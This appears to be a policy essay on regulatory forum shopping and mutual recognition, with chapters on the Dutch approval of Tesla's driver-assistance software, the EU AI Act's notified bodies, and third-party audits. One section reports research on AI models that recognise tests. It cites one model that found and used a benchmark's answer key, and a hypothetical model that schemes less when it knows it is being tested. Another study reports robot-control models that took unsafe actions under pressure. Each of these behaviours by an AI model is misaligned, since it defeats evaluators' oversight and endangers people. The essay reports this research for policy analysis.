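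California allows AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that operates in both states will probably prepare one report in time for the shorter deadline. California thus benefits from New York's stricter rule without recognising it, much as other states benefited from California's limits on car emissions.

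Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, large developers will need an annual independent audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states. Initially, the developer's choice of auditor will matter most in Illinois. If other states later accepted the same audit instead of requiring their own, a lenient auditor in one state would affect them all, and auditors would have a role much like Europe's notified bodies. Developers would have good reason to ask for this, since separate audits for each state would be expensive and would give more outsiders access to a frontier model's secrets.

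## What did the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance software show?

The AI Act leaves cars to an older EU system called type approval. A national authority checks a vehicle model or component against the rules, and its certificate lets the maker sell every copy in all 27 member states. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch authority, RDW, used an exception in this system to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. About a dozen other states have since accepted the Dutch decision, and all 27 may vote on it on 15 December 2026.

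### Type approval after the Volkswagen scandal

A car maker may apply to the approval authority of any member state. Once that authority approves the vehicle, the others must normally admit it. RDW alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their parts.

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that limited pollution only during laboratory tests. European authorities had approved cars with the same software. Other states had depended largely on the approving authority to find and correct such mistakes, so the EU rewrote its type approval law. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2017 that included a passage on these "defeat devices" (Council of the EU, 2017). The new law, Regulation 2018/858, has applied since September 2020.

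Under the amended EU rules (EUR-Lex, 2024), each member state must test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 new ones it registers, with a minimum of five. The Commission runs its own tests, and may not use the company that did the original tests. It can fine a maker up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. It also assesses every authority that grants approvals, normally once every five years, and checks a random sample of its decisions. But these visits last at most three days, and the authority knows the date in advance, just as the breast implant maker PIP knew when auditors would visit its factory.

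The law is stricter about repeat applications than the medical device rules, which only require a maker to disclose an earlier refusal. A car maker may apply to only one authority. If that authority refuses, or the maker withdraws the application, no other authority may consider the same type of vehicle, and a slightly altered version does not count as a new type. In the earlier example of 27 authorities, such a ban would cut the share of unsafe systems approved from 65% to 40%. The share would remain that high because makers could still go straight to the lenient authority. A maker with only one attempt also has more reason to choose its authority carefully.

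### An exception for new technology

Ordinary type approval assumes that suitable rules already exist. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that Tesla's system did not fully meet UN Regulation 171, the international rule for driver assistance. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that under current law, drivers are generally expected to keep their hands on the wheel outside motorways, and functions are expected to be separate, whereas Tesla uses a single system for everything.

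Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) covers such cases. The maker applies to one authority, explains why the technology can't meet certain rules, and presents test results proving that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The authority may then grant a provisional approval for its own country, and must send the file to the Commission and the other states. Each of those states may accept the approval for its own territory by notifying the first authority in writing.

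The Commission then drafts a decision for the whole EU, and a committee of national officials votes on it. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

| | Ordinary type approval | Article 39, before the vote | Article 39, after a yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | The product meets all the rules | It is at least as safe as the rules it can't meet would make it | The same as before the vote |
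| Where the approval counts | All member states | The approving state and any state that accepts it | All member states |
| Whether another state can keep the product out | Only if it finds a danger or a breach of the rules | Yes, by not accepting the approval | Only if it finds a danger or a breach of the rules |

Host jurisdictions therefore have more control over an Article 39 approval than over a ship's flag or a medical device certificate. Europe's privacy authorities can also outvote the authority leading a case, but Article 39 lets the other states withhold recognition until they have voted.

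The effect of a failed vote is less clear. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. But RDW said in November 2025 that without a majority the Dutch approval would stay valid in the Netherlands and other states could still adopt it.

Both may be right, because a failed vote is not a refusal. Provisional approvals end six months after the Commission formally refuses authorisation. But if the committee reaches no majority either way, the Commission can't adopt its draft decision. A deadlock could therefore leave the approvals in force in the Netherlands and wherever else authorities have accepted them.

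### What RDW tested

RDW had already approved Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver assistance system, for Europe in 2015. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* that Swedish officials later said this process had relied on a legal loophole. But Tesla also had an ordinary reason to apply in the Netherlands, because its European head office is in Amsterdam.

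In November 2025 Tesla asked its drivers on X to thank RDW for agreeing to a schedule that aimed for a decision in February. RDW replied that the messages were wasting its staff's time and would not affect the schedule. It granted the approval in April.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work, including over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review the company's statistics. Many smaller authorities would struggle to do this much work.

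Under the approval, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to retake it immediately, and they remain responsible for the car. Sensors check whether their eyes are on the road. If a driver keeps looking away, the system issues warnings and eventually becomes temporarily unavailable.

When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it called the system at least as safe. The weaker claim is closer to what Article 39 requires. Outsiders can't check either claim because RDW, citing commercial secrecy, limits what it publishes.

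RDW also reported that by mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. This is weak evidence about serious accidents. The Netherlands has roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometres driven, so ordinary drivers would probably also cover 24 million without one. By a common rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the system was no deadlier than ordinary driving would take about 600 million kilometres without a death, or nearly five years at the early Dutch pace. Injuries and near misses are more common, so a comparison based on them would take less time.

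### Who accepted the approval, and who checked it

Lithuania was the first to accept the Dutch approval, and Estonia followed by the end of May, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, is a road safety organisation in Brussels that opposed the rapid approvals. Belgium and Denmark had joined by 12 June, when ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of most other states (ETSC, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026). These countries may have read the Dutch file closely, but they did not have time to repeat much of the testing.

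Finland took longer to decide. In June, its transport agency, Traficom, explained why it had not yet done so, although its overall view of the system was positive. It found that, compared with a human driver, the software often made safer decisions and usually reacted faster. It also noted that Tesla warns in its manual that the car may suddenly make mistakes, and the approval relies on the driver to correct them.

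Traficom doubted that drivers could always do this. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grab it, perhaps while it is turning, and keep watching the traffic. This would be hardest at speed on a slippery road. Finnish officials also questioned how well a camera-based system could overtake on two-way roads with bends and hills, and how wear on older cars would affect it.

Another concern was that drivers could set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, which would allow 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 80. Tesla argued that the software sometimes misreads limits and that a car driving strictly at the limit can disrupt traffic. Traficom accepted that drivers need some flexibility but pointed out that the setting also allowed deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland.

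Finland had little reason to hurry, since only about 6,500 of its 2.7 million cars could use the software. But a yes vote would also oblige the Commission to adapt the rules to the new technology. Traficom expected this to take about two years, after which every car maker could use the technology.

ETSC objected to the approval itself. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), sent six days after the decision, argued that the system appeared to go beyond even the planned changes to the UN rule. Its letter to ministers cited two American federal investigations of the software, one of them into cars running red lights. RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable. ETSC also argued that no public evidence showed a safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. That is a fair reply to RDW's claim that the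 system improves road safety, but Article 39 requires only equal safety.

### Tesla's pressure and its safety data

In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish officials misleading safety figures. Tesla claimed the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers and could have saved 32,000 lives. Ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the figures had played no part in RDW's positive assessment, and refused to pause the approval.

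In October, Reuters published a longer investigation, which Claims Journal reprinted as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). It drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. According to the emails, Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive and pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the tests. RDW staff often replied in a conciliatory tone and wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation who read the emails raised concerns about RDW's impartiality.

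RDW replied that such contact with a manufacturer is routine and does not compromise its independence. This is partly convincing for a new technology, because no standard test exists and the authority has to discuss methods with the company that built the system. But that does not justify letting the company influence how rigorous the tests are. The report shows that Tesla pressed RDW, but not that the final tests were too weak.

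The investigation also examined a European safety study that Tesla had sent to regulators in other countries. The study compared Tesla engineers using the software with ordinary owners driving Teslas. The engineers knew how the software worked, so their results may not apply to customers. The sample was also too small to compare crash rates, and Tesla instead counted events such as honking and hard braking. Seven researchers agreed that the study gave no evidence for Tesla's claim that the software prevents fatal crashes.

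The minister's answer does not fully settle whether RDW's analysis had the same weakness. RDW says it compared recent Teslas without the software to test vehicles that had it. If Tesla's trained drivers also drove those test vehicles, the comparison may make the system look safer than it would be with customers driving. RDW may have allowed for this, since it had more data than Reuters describes in Tesla's study and also ran its own tests.

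### The changes before the vote

The larger states did not simply accept the Dutch approval. France first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then said in September that it would run its own tests. A Belgian safety group reported that month that the software often misread speed limits. This finding partly supported Tesla's argument that drivers need some flexibility, but it also meant a driver could end up far above the real limit. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on governments to reject two of the system's speed functions.

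Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September, and they agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving, because Bilger's ministry considered the old name misleading. In October Bilger backed fast approval for the whole EU and said that Germany would otherwise consider what it could do alone.

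On 3 November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including the cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). According to Jakobi, the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the system warns inattentive drivers earlier. On 10 November the Netherlands sent the Commission a revised list of changes.

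The committee met twice without voting, and the Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). By then Italy had become the most populous country to begin a rollout. A Commission letter, described by Jakobi on 2 December, said that all the parties still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

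On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote yes. His ministry had asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so they could have blocked the approval with only a few allies. Their support makes approval likely but not certain, since 15 states have to agree.

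### Did one approval set the terms for the rest?

Critics saw the Dutch approval as a case of one permissive jurisdiction weakening rules that rely on mutual recognition. Tesla needed to convince only one authority, and ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected that the whole EU might allow hands-off driving because of that one approval. Reuters found that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote. Several small states accepted the approval within weeks, while it still allowed drivers to exceed the speed limit by 50%. By the time the larger states negotiated, tens of thousands of people were already using the software, and the talks were mostly about what to change.

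RDW's supporters can reply that a competent authority spent 18 months on the tests, and that the other states then improved the result. No state had to accept the approval early, and those that refused kept their votes. Without those votes, Tesla would have had much less reason to accept the lower speed margin, the new name or the stricter monitoring of drivers. Having a lead authority do most of the testing while others review its work also saves 26 countries from repeating the tests.

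The strongest evidence against RDW is the 50% speed margin. This was a visible design choice that anyone could question without running tests, yet RDW approved it, then approved a much lower margin after other states objected. There is little public evidence for or against the tests themselves. The states that forced changes focused mainly on speed, warnings and the software's name. Finland's question about regaining control on a slippery road is harder to answer, and the new requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h hardly affects Finland, where the highest speed limit is 120 km/h.

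A yes vote would fit both readings. The most useful evidence for telling them apart would be a second authority's tests of the version that RDW approved in April, done without relying on the Dutch results. The French tests could come close to this if France publishes them. If they found dangers that RDW had missed, that would suggest RDW's checks were weak. If they found nothing new, that would support RDW, unless France used the same methods and missed the same faults.

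The full correspondence could show which tests Tesla persuaded RDW to drop or change, and whether RDW demanded improvements before April that the public never heard about. It would also help to know whether Tesla approached other authorities first and why it chose the Dutch one.

Accident records will matter more in the long run. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. If RDW published those reports, along with the distance driven with the software on, researchers could compare Teslas using the software with similar Teslas without it and see whether crashes became rarer after the November changes.

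RDW's refusal rate would be less informative, even though authorities must publish lists of the approvals they have granted, refused and withdrawn. Most of RDW's 50,000 decisions a year concern routine parts, and makers often fix faults before an authority refuses approval.

Other states could review and change Tesla's system only because it broke existing rules and so needed a vote. If the EU authorises it and then adapts those rules, later systems of the same kind could go through ordinary type approval. A maker could again choose any authority, and the other states would have to accept that authority's decision unless they could show a danger or a breach of the rules.

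## Do the lessons from ships, devices and patents apply to AI?

Tesla's software came inside a car, so each country could test it on its own roads and decide whether to let it in. But most AI systems reach users over the internet, so there may be nothing to stop at a border. The table compares high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act with three older cases.

| | Ships | Medical devices in the EU | European patents | High-risk AI in the EU |
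|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host recognises | The ship's nationality | A notified body's certificate | A grant by the European Patent Office | A notified body's certificate or, for most listed uses, the provider's own declaration |
| Whether the host may refuse | Not the nationality, but it can detain the ship or ban it from port | Only if it finds a danger or a breach | Not after validation, though a court can revoke the patent | Only if it finds a danger or a breach |
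| Whether anyone can inspect on arrival | Yes, in port | Authorities can test units on sale | Anyone can read the patent | Authorities can try the system and demand documents, but nothing physical need arrive |
| How soon harm shows | At once in a wreck, and poor upkeep shows earlier | Often after years | When the owner demands money | At once in a crash, perhaps never in a refused job application |
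| Who has reason to complain | Crews, coastal states, insurers | Patients, who may not know the cause | Competitors, who know the technology | People who may not know that AI was involved |
| How easily the product moves | The owner can change the flag, but the ship still needs ports | Makers can sell it across the EU, and surgeons can't easily take an implant back out | It stays in the countries it covers | The provider can run it from anywhere, and people can copy some models freely |

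Medical devices are the closest match to AI. In both cases the maker often pays its own assessor, and the people at risk can't judge the product. Patents are a poor guide because a rival firm has the knowledge and money to challenge a bad patent, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system has neither. Ships move easily, as AI does, but they have to call at ports, where they can be inspected, and an online service doesn't.

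AI also has two advantages over the older products. Copies of a program are identical, so ten authorities could test the same system in the same week if the provider gave them access. A provider that runs a system on its own servers can also correct or withdraw it for everyone within hours, which a maker of hip implants cannot do.

### Approvals that go out of date

When PIP departed from its approved implant design, it left purchase records. An AI provider can replace the model behind an online service overnight, and customers may not notice. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. This exemption is sensible for systems designed to keep learning, but the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

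*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats a test result as valid only for the version tested. It recommends that auditors record the version, the date, the settings and the connected tools, partly to guard against unannounced updates. The tools matter because the same model can behave very differently in another product.

An experiment with robots shows how large that difference can be. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which an ordinary instruction hid a danger. In one, the operator asked the robot to put anything that needed cooling in the fridge, but one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for reagents. The models were given each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm, and always had the same information about the danger. If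 a model refused, the operator pressed it to go ahead.

Models chose the unsafe action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of simulator episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was as safe as OpenAI's models in chat, but its rate rose from 2% there to 80% in the simulator. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead.

The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed no measurable increase. The whole increase came from the three models with public weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Six models and eleven simulated tasks can't show whether publishing the weights contributed, since the developers may have trained their models differently. But the result is a clear reason not to reuse a chat test as evidence about a robot. The AI Act partly guards against this because it requires systems to be assessed for their intended purpose, so an assessor who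 accepts old chat results for a new use would be making an avoidable mistake.

Publicly released weights cause a separate problem for mutual recognition, because anyone who has them can run and alter a copy. An authority that withdraws a model's certificate can't recall those copies. Whoever builds a high-risk system from such a model has duties under the AI Act, but an authority has to find the builder before it can enforce those duties.

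### Models that recognise a test

Like Volkswagen's diesel software, an AI model may behave differently under test, even if nobody programmed it to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of AI conversations and computer work came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. The models were asked directly, so the results don't show that they think about the question unprompted or act on the answer.

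Vishwarupe and colleagues collected cases in which AI models seem to recognize that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was answering a set of difficult web research questions when it guessed that they came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also looked for signs of test recognition inside its models. It found them in 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and under 1% of real conversations, though such signs don't prove that the model behaved differently.

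Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the effect by subtracting the rate of a behaviour in realistic conditions from its rate in tests the model can recognise as tests. In their invented example, a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, which is under the safety limit of 10%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, far over the limit, even though the model passed the test.

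The assessor has to compare a system's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic conditions. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely, and adding realistic tasks doesn't help if the assessor reports a single average. Two systems can both behave well half the time overall, even if one does so in every obvious test and never in realistic conditions, while the other does so half the time in each.

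Researchers disagree about how much it matters that AI models can recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which the effects differed in size and direction across models. In one, adding or removing written reasoning about being tested barely changed the answers of models with public weights, but other researchers used the same method and did change how often models acted covertly. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test because it believes nothing real is at stake, which would make a safe system look dangerous.

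An AI system that can detect the standard test could pass it in every country. A strict authority would then do no better than a lenient one unless it paid for unfamiliar, realistic tests. Under mutual recognition, an applicant could avoid those tests by choosing a country that uses only the standard one.

### What could serve as a port

An AI equivalent of port inspection would have to control something a provider needs in the host country, such as customers, an app store or computing power.

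The most direct approach is to apply the host's rules wherever people use the product. The AI Act covers providers based outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. A provider that wants European customers therefore gains little by settling in a country without AI rules, just as a ship gains little by registering in a state that never joined the safety conventions. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe such laws as one way a government can respond when foreign companies evade its rules. Another is to tolerate the evasion, which takes fewer resources.

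A host can get results this way from a company with customers and a reputation to protect. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), an essay for the American legal site Lawfare, describes how OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 over regulatory questions. But this approach does little about a lenient EU member, since a provider certified there has already complied on paper. Only market surveillance can catch any mistakes, and several member states have been slow to set it up.

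App stores offer a more limited way to block AI products. Apple and Google could remove an app in one country at an authority's request, which would hurt a consumer chatbot but would not affect a hiring program that employers open in a web browser.

Nussbaum expects governments to make large technology companies help with enforcement, as they made banks help against money laundering. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the obvious candidates. American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market (Toma 2026, *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*), so a few firms could check many AI services. However, a cloud provider may not know what a customer's model does without reading confidential data, and a small model can run on its owner's machines. Nussbaum also concedes that controls on money laundering have not worked very well.

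Another difficulty is that the government best placed to use this gate may not be the host's. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disagreed that this justified a recall, but it switched both models off for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Toma writes that European businesses and governments lost access until the United States lifted the restrictions some weeks later.

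A strict home jurisdiction can protect people everywhere at once by ordering a remotely run model shut down, whereas no flag state could have stopped a whole fleet in an evening. If the home jurisdiction is lenient, a country where the model is used cannot shut it down everywhere, but it can still order the provider to stop serving its own territory.

Large buyers can act without government involvement. A hospital group can insist on testing a system with its own patients' records, whatever certificate the system has, and it has good reason to, since it will have to deal with the mistakes. An employer has less reason to check a hiring program for unfair rejections, because the rejected applicants bear the harm.

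### The dispute over AI havens

In his essay, Nussbaum warns about "offshore" AI. He imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with misinformation, which its own country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. No single authority sees the whole operation. He adds that if shipowners could escape regulation even though ships are huge and easy to track, software will be harder still to control.

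The ship comparison supports the warning less than it seems to, because the largest open registries have respectable inspection records. Nussbaum's firm is more like the operators of tankers that carry sanctioned oil under false flags, since neither wants anyone's approval. Neither stricter certification nor an agreement on whose certificates to accept would affect such a firm. Nussbaum's prediction that powerful models would become smaller and spread to less careful organisations is the more serious part of the argument, because those organisations have less to lose if a host shuts them out.

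Others would welcome AI havens. A 2025 article republished by Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, recommends competition between governments instead of central control, arguing that it would improve them just as having a Burger King across the street improves McDonald's. It proposes Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI companies. It also warns the United States that American ship registries fell from half of the world's capacity in the 1950s to 0.57% today.

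The article is right that licensing can protect established companies, which can afford the lawyers. But a bad burger harms the person who bought it, whereas an unsafe AI system approved in one country may hurt people in another. The shipping figures also show only where owners register their ships, and ships that left the American register must still meet safety rules when they call at American ports.

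The article mostly praises the four countries for low taxes, easy company formation and public support, none of which loosens another country's safety rules. As an EU member, Estonia could offer lighter supervision but not looser AI rules, and the article doesn't suggest that it should supervise more lightly.

Lancieri and colleagues predict that countries will insist on their own rules for matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where it benefits them. They expect neither a spread of small havens nor a single world standard. They argue that a company facing a new rule can comply, evade it or leave the market, and that governments anticipate this when they write the rules. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt the EU's AI rules worldwide the way Apple adopted the EU's choice of charging socket.

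Their most interesting candidate for a haven is the United States. They read President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move there. But the United States is large and already has most of the leading developers, so it can be permissive without needing to attract anyone, and its choices affect far more users than El Salvador's could.

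### Threats to leave and actual moves

In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, United Nations University rector Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers might move to places with fewer safety requirements, but he names no developer that has done so. His proposed remedy includes mutual recognition of core safety standards. That would remove one reason to move, the cost of repeated checks, but companies could then look for the country where it is easiest to get a certificate that the others accept.

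The best-known threat came from OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave Europe because of the draft AI Act, and two days later said it had no plans to go, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Companies have more often held back products. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their newest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Withholding a product puts pressure on regulators, but it doesn't undermine the rules as a lenient approval would, because it keeps the product away from the people the rules protect.

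According to UTS (2026), an Australian university, Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and replaced its Chinese structure with a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company. The motives for the move were unrelated to AI safety rules. The founders wanted Western capital and feared American scrutiny of investment in a Chinese company. Gordon (2026) adds in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that a Singaporean company might also find it easier to obtain advanced American chips.

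The move also failed to put Manus out of China's reach. After Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion, Chinese authorities barred two of its founders from leaving the country and, in April 2026, blocked the deal. By August Manus was resuming independent operations, CNA reported (2026). Some observers think other Chinese firms can still relocate through Singapore if they handle it better, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from the start, so there would be no relocation to record.

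Another company, the Berlin AI start-up Langdock, moved towards the stricter rules. In March 2025 its chief executive said a move to the United States was still possible, according to Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025). Eighteen months later Langdock spent millions moving its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). It hopes to become a large European cloud provider, so the move probably reflects its choice of customers more than any liking for regulation.

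Governments have also tried to attract developers. After the American order against Anthropic, Austria proposed that the EU consider hosting the company, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. Toma doubts that hosting the company would have brought much independence. Anthropic would still have needed American chips and cloud services, which Washington could have restricted instead.

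There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer changing country to escape safety rules, but this is weak evidence that none will, because few such rules have taken effect. Relocation may also be the wrong thing to watch, since a provider can apply to a more lenient assessor abroad without moving. If forum shopping happens, the first sign should be certain notified bodies attracting applicants from far away.

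## Which safeguards keep applicants from picking the easiest assessor?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a face recognition system can usually choose any notified body in the EU that covers such systems, and it pays that body. Most of the Act's safeguards don't restrict this choice. They discourage providers from trying a second body, remove weak assessors and let other countries take a bad system off the market. A more direct remedy is to take the choice away from the applicant. When researchers did this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, false reports fell by about 80%.

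### Limits on second attempts

A provider that applies to a notified body must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other body, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. This stops a provider from sending one file to five assessors and keeping the first approval, but it does much less to prevent repeat applications. Read literally, the declaration might cover an application that another body has already refused, but a provider that has revised its file can argue that the new application is not the same one.

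Article 45 requires a notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate to inform all other notified bodies and the authority that supervises it. The next assessor should therefore know about an earlier refusal even if the provider, which does not have to disclose it, doesn't mention it.

Under Article 53 of the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, a manufacturer must disclose any application it withdrew before the assessor decided, as well as earlier refusals (Advisera, *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). The first assessor must also tell the others about the withdrawal. The AI Act has no such rule, so a provider that expects a refusal can withdraw and apply to another assessor without that assessor hearing about it.

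Disclosure adds little burden, but neither law obliges the next assessor to refuse. A careful assessor will check first for the faults the previous one found, while a lenient one can ignore them. Disclosure therefore has most effect on the assessors who were least likely to approve an unsafe system anyway. The record of disclosure is also short, because device makers have had to disclose refusals only since 2021. Since then, long waiting lists have given assessors little need to compete for clients.

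Outsiders can't see refusals, because assessors and authorities must keep them confidential, but they will be able to see who certified what. Before a biometric system goes on sale, the provider must enter its address and the name of its notified body in an EU database. Systems for police and migration authorities go into a non-public section. Anyone could then see from the public entries which notified bodies attract applicants from far away.

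### Removing a weak assessor

Under Article 36, if an assessor no longer meets the requirements or neglects its duties, the national authority that designated it must investigate without delay and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. If the authority changes the designation, it must also identify the certificates the assessor should not have issued, make the assessor suspend or withdraw them, and report its findings to the Commission and the other member states within three months.

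This works when a weak assessor is in a strict state. In a lenient state the authority itself may be the problem, so Article 37 lets the Commission investigate too. If the Commission finds a notified body unfit and the state does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. That should be quicker than taking the state to court, although a committee of member states has to consider the decision first.

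Outside pressure has worked before. When experts from the Commission and other member states began to visit medical device certifiers, about one in eight lost the right to approve devices. But those teams visited every certifier, whereas the Commission acts under Article 37 only when it has reason to doubt one. Article 38 adds a group in which notified bodies coordinate their work, and strict assessors that lose clients to a lenient rival would have a motive to complain there. But security laboratories with high standards made similar complaints about lost business, and nobody is known to have lost a licence as a result.

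The 2026 amendment lets some AI assessors seek designation under the AI Act and certain product laws together. Medical device law already uses joint assessments, so some of these assessors may receive joint visits.

Removing an assessor also affects providers who did nothing wrong. If an authority withdraws a designation, the assessor's sound certificates stay valid for nine months only if another notified body takes over responsibility for the systems and the authority in the provider's own country confirms that the systems pose no risk. That authority can then extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to a limit of 12 months. It may want a local company to keep selling, so it is not the most reliable judge of the risk.

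### Letting host states remove a system

Suppose a lenient notified body certifies a face recognition system and shops in Spain start using it. If the Spanish market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think the system is dangerous, the authority must evaluate it. The authority can demand the provider's documents and data, with remote access where appropriate, and can ask for the source code if everything else is insufficient.

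If the system breaks the rules, the authority gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The provider must correct every copy in the EU, not only those in Spain. If it fails to act, Spain can ban the system in its own market and notify the Commission and the other member states.

The other states then have three months to object. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the ban counts as justified and every state must act against the system. If someone objects, the Commission decides within six months of Spain's notification. Its decision binds all the other states if it favours Spain; otherwise Spain must lift the ban. The deadlines are much shorter for practices that the Act prohibits.

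Under Article 82, an authority can require changes to a certified system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. Host states therefore have more power over these systems than ports have over a ship's nationality, and a finding in one country can protect people in all the others.

These safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem. Port inspectors board ships routinely, and EU vehicle law sets a minimum number of cars for each state to test, but the AI Act sets no such minimum for AI systems. A state that tests a system also pays the whole cost while all 27 member states share the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The Act provides for joint investigations and shared EU testing facilities, which could reduce that incentive if governments fund them.

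### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a firm no longer picks its own auditor. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported the results to the state's pollution board.

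The system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

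The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random half of them moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, giving more factories to audit firms with more teams.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
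- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at a sample of these factories so the researchers could compare the two systems.

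Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

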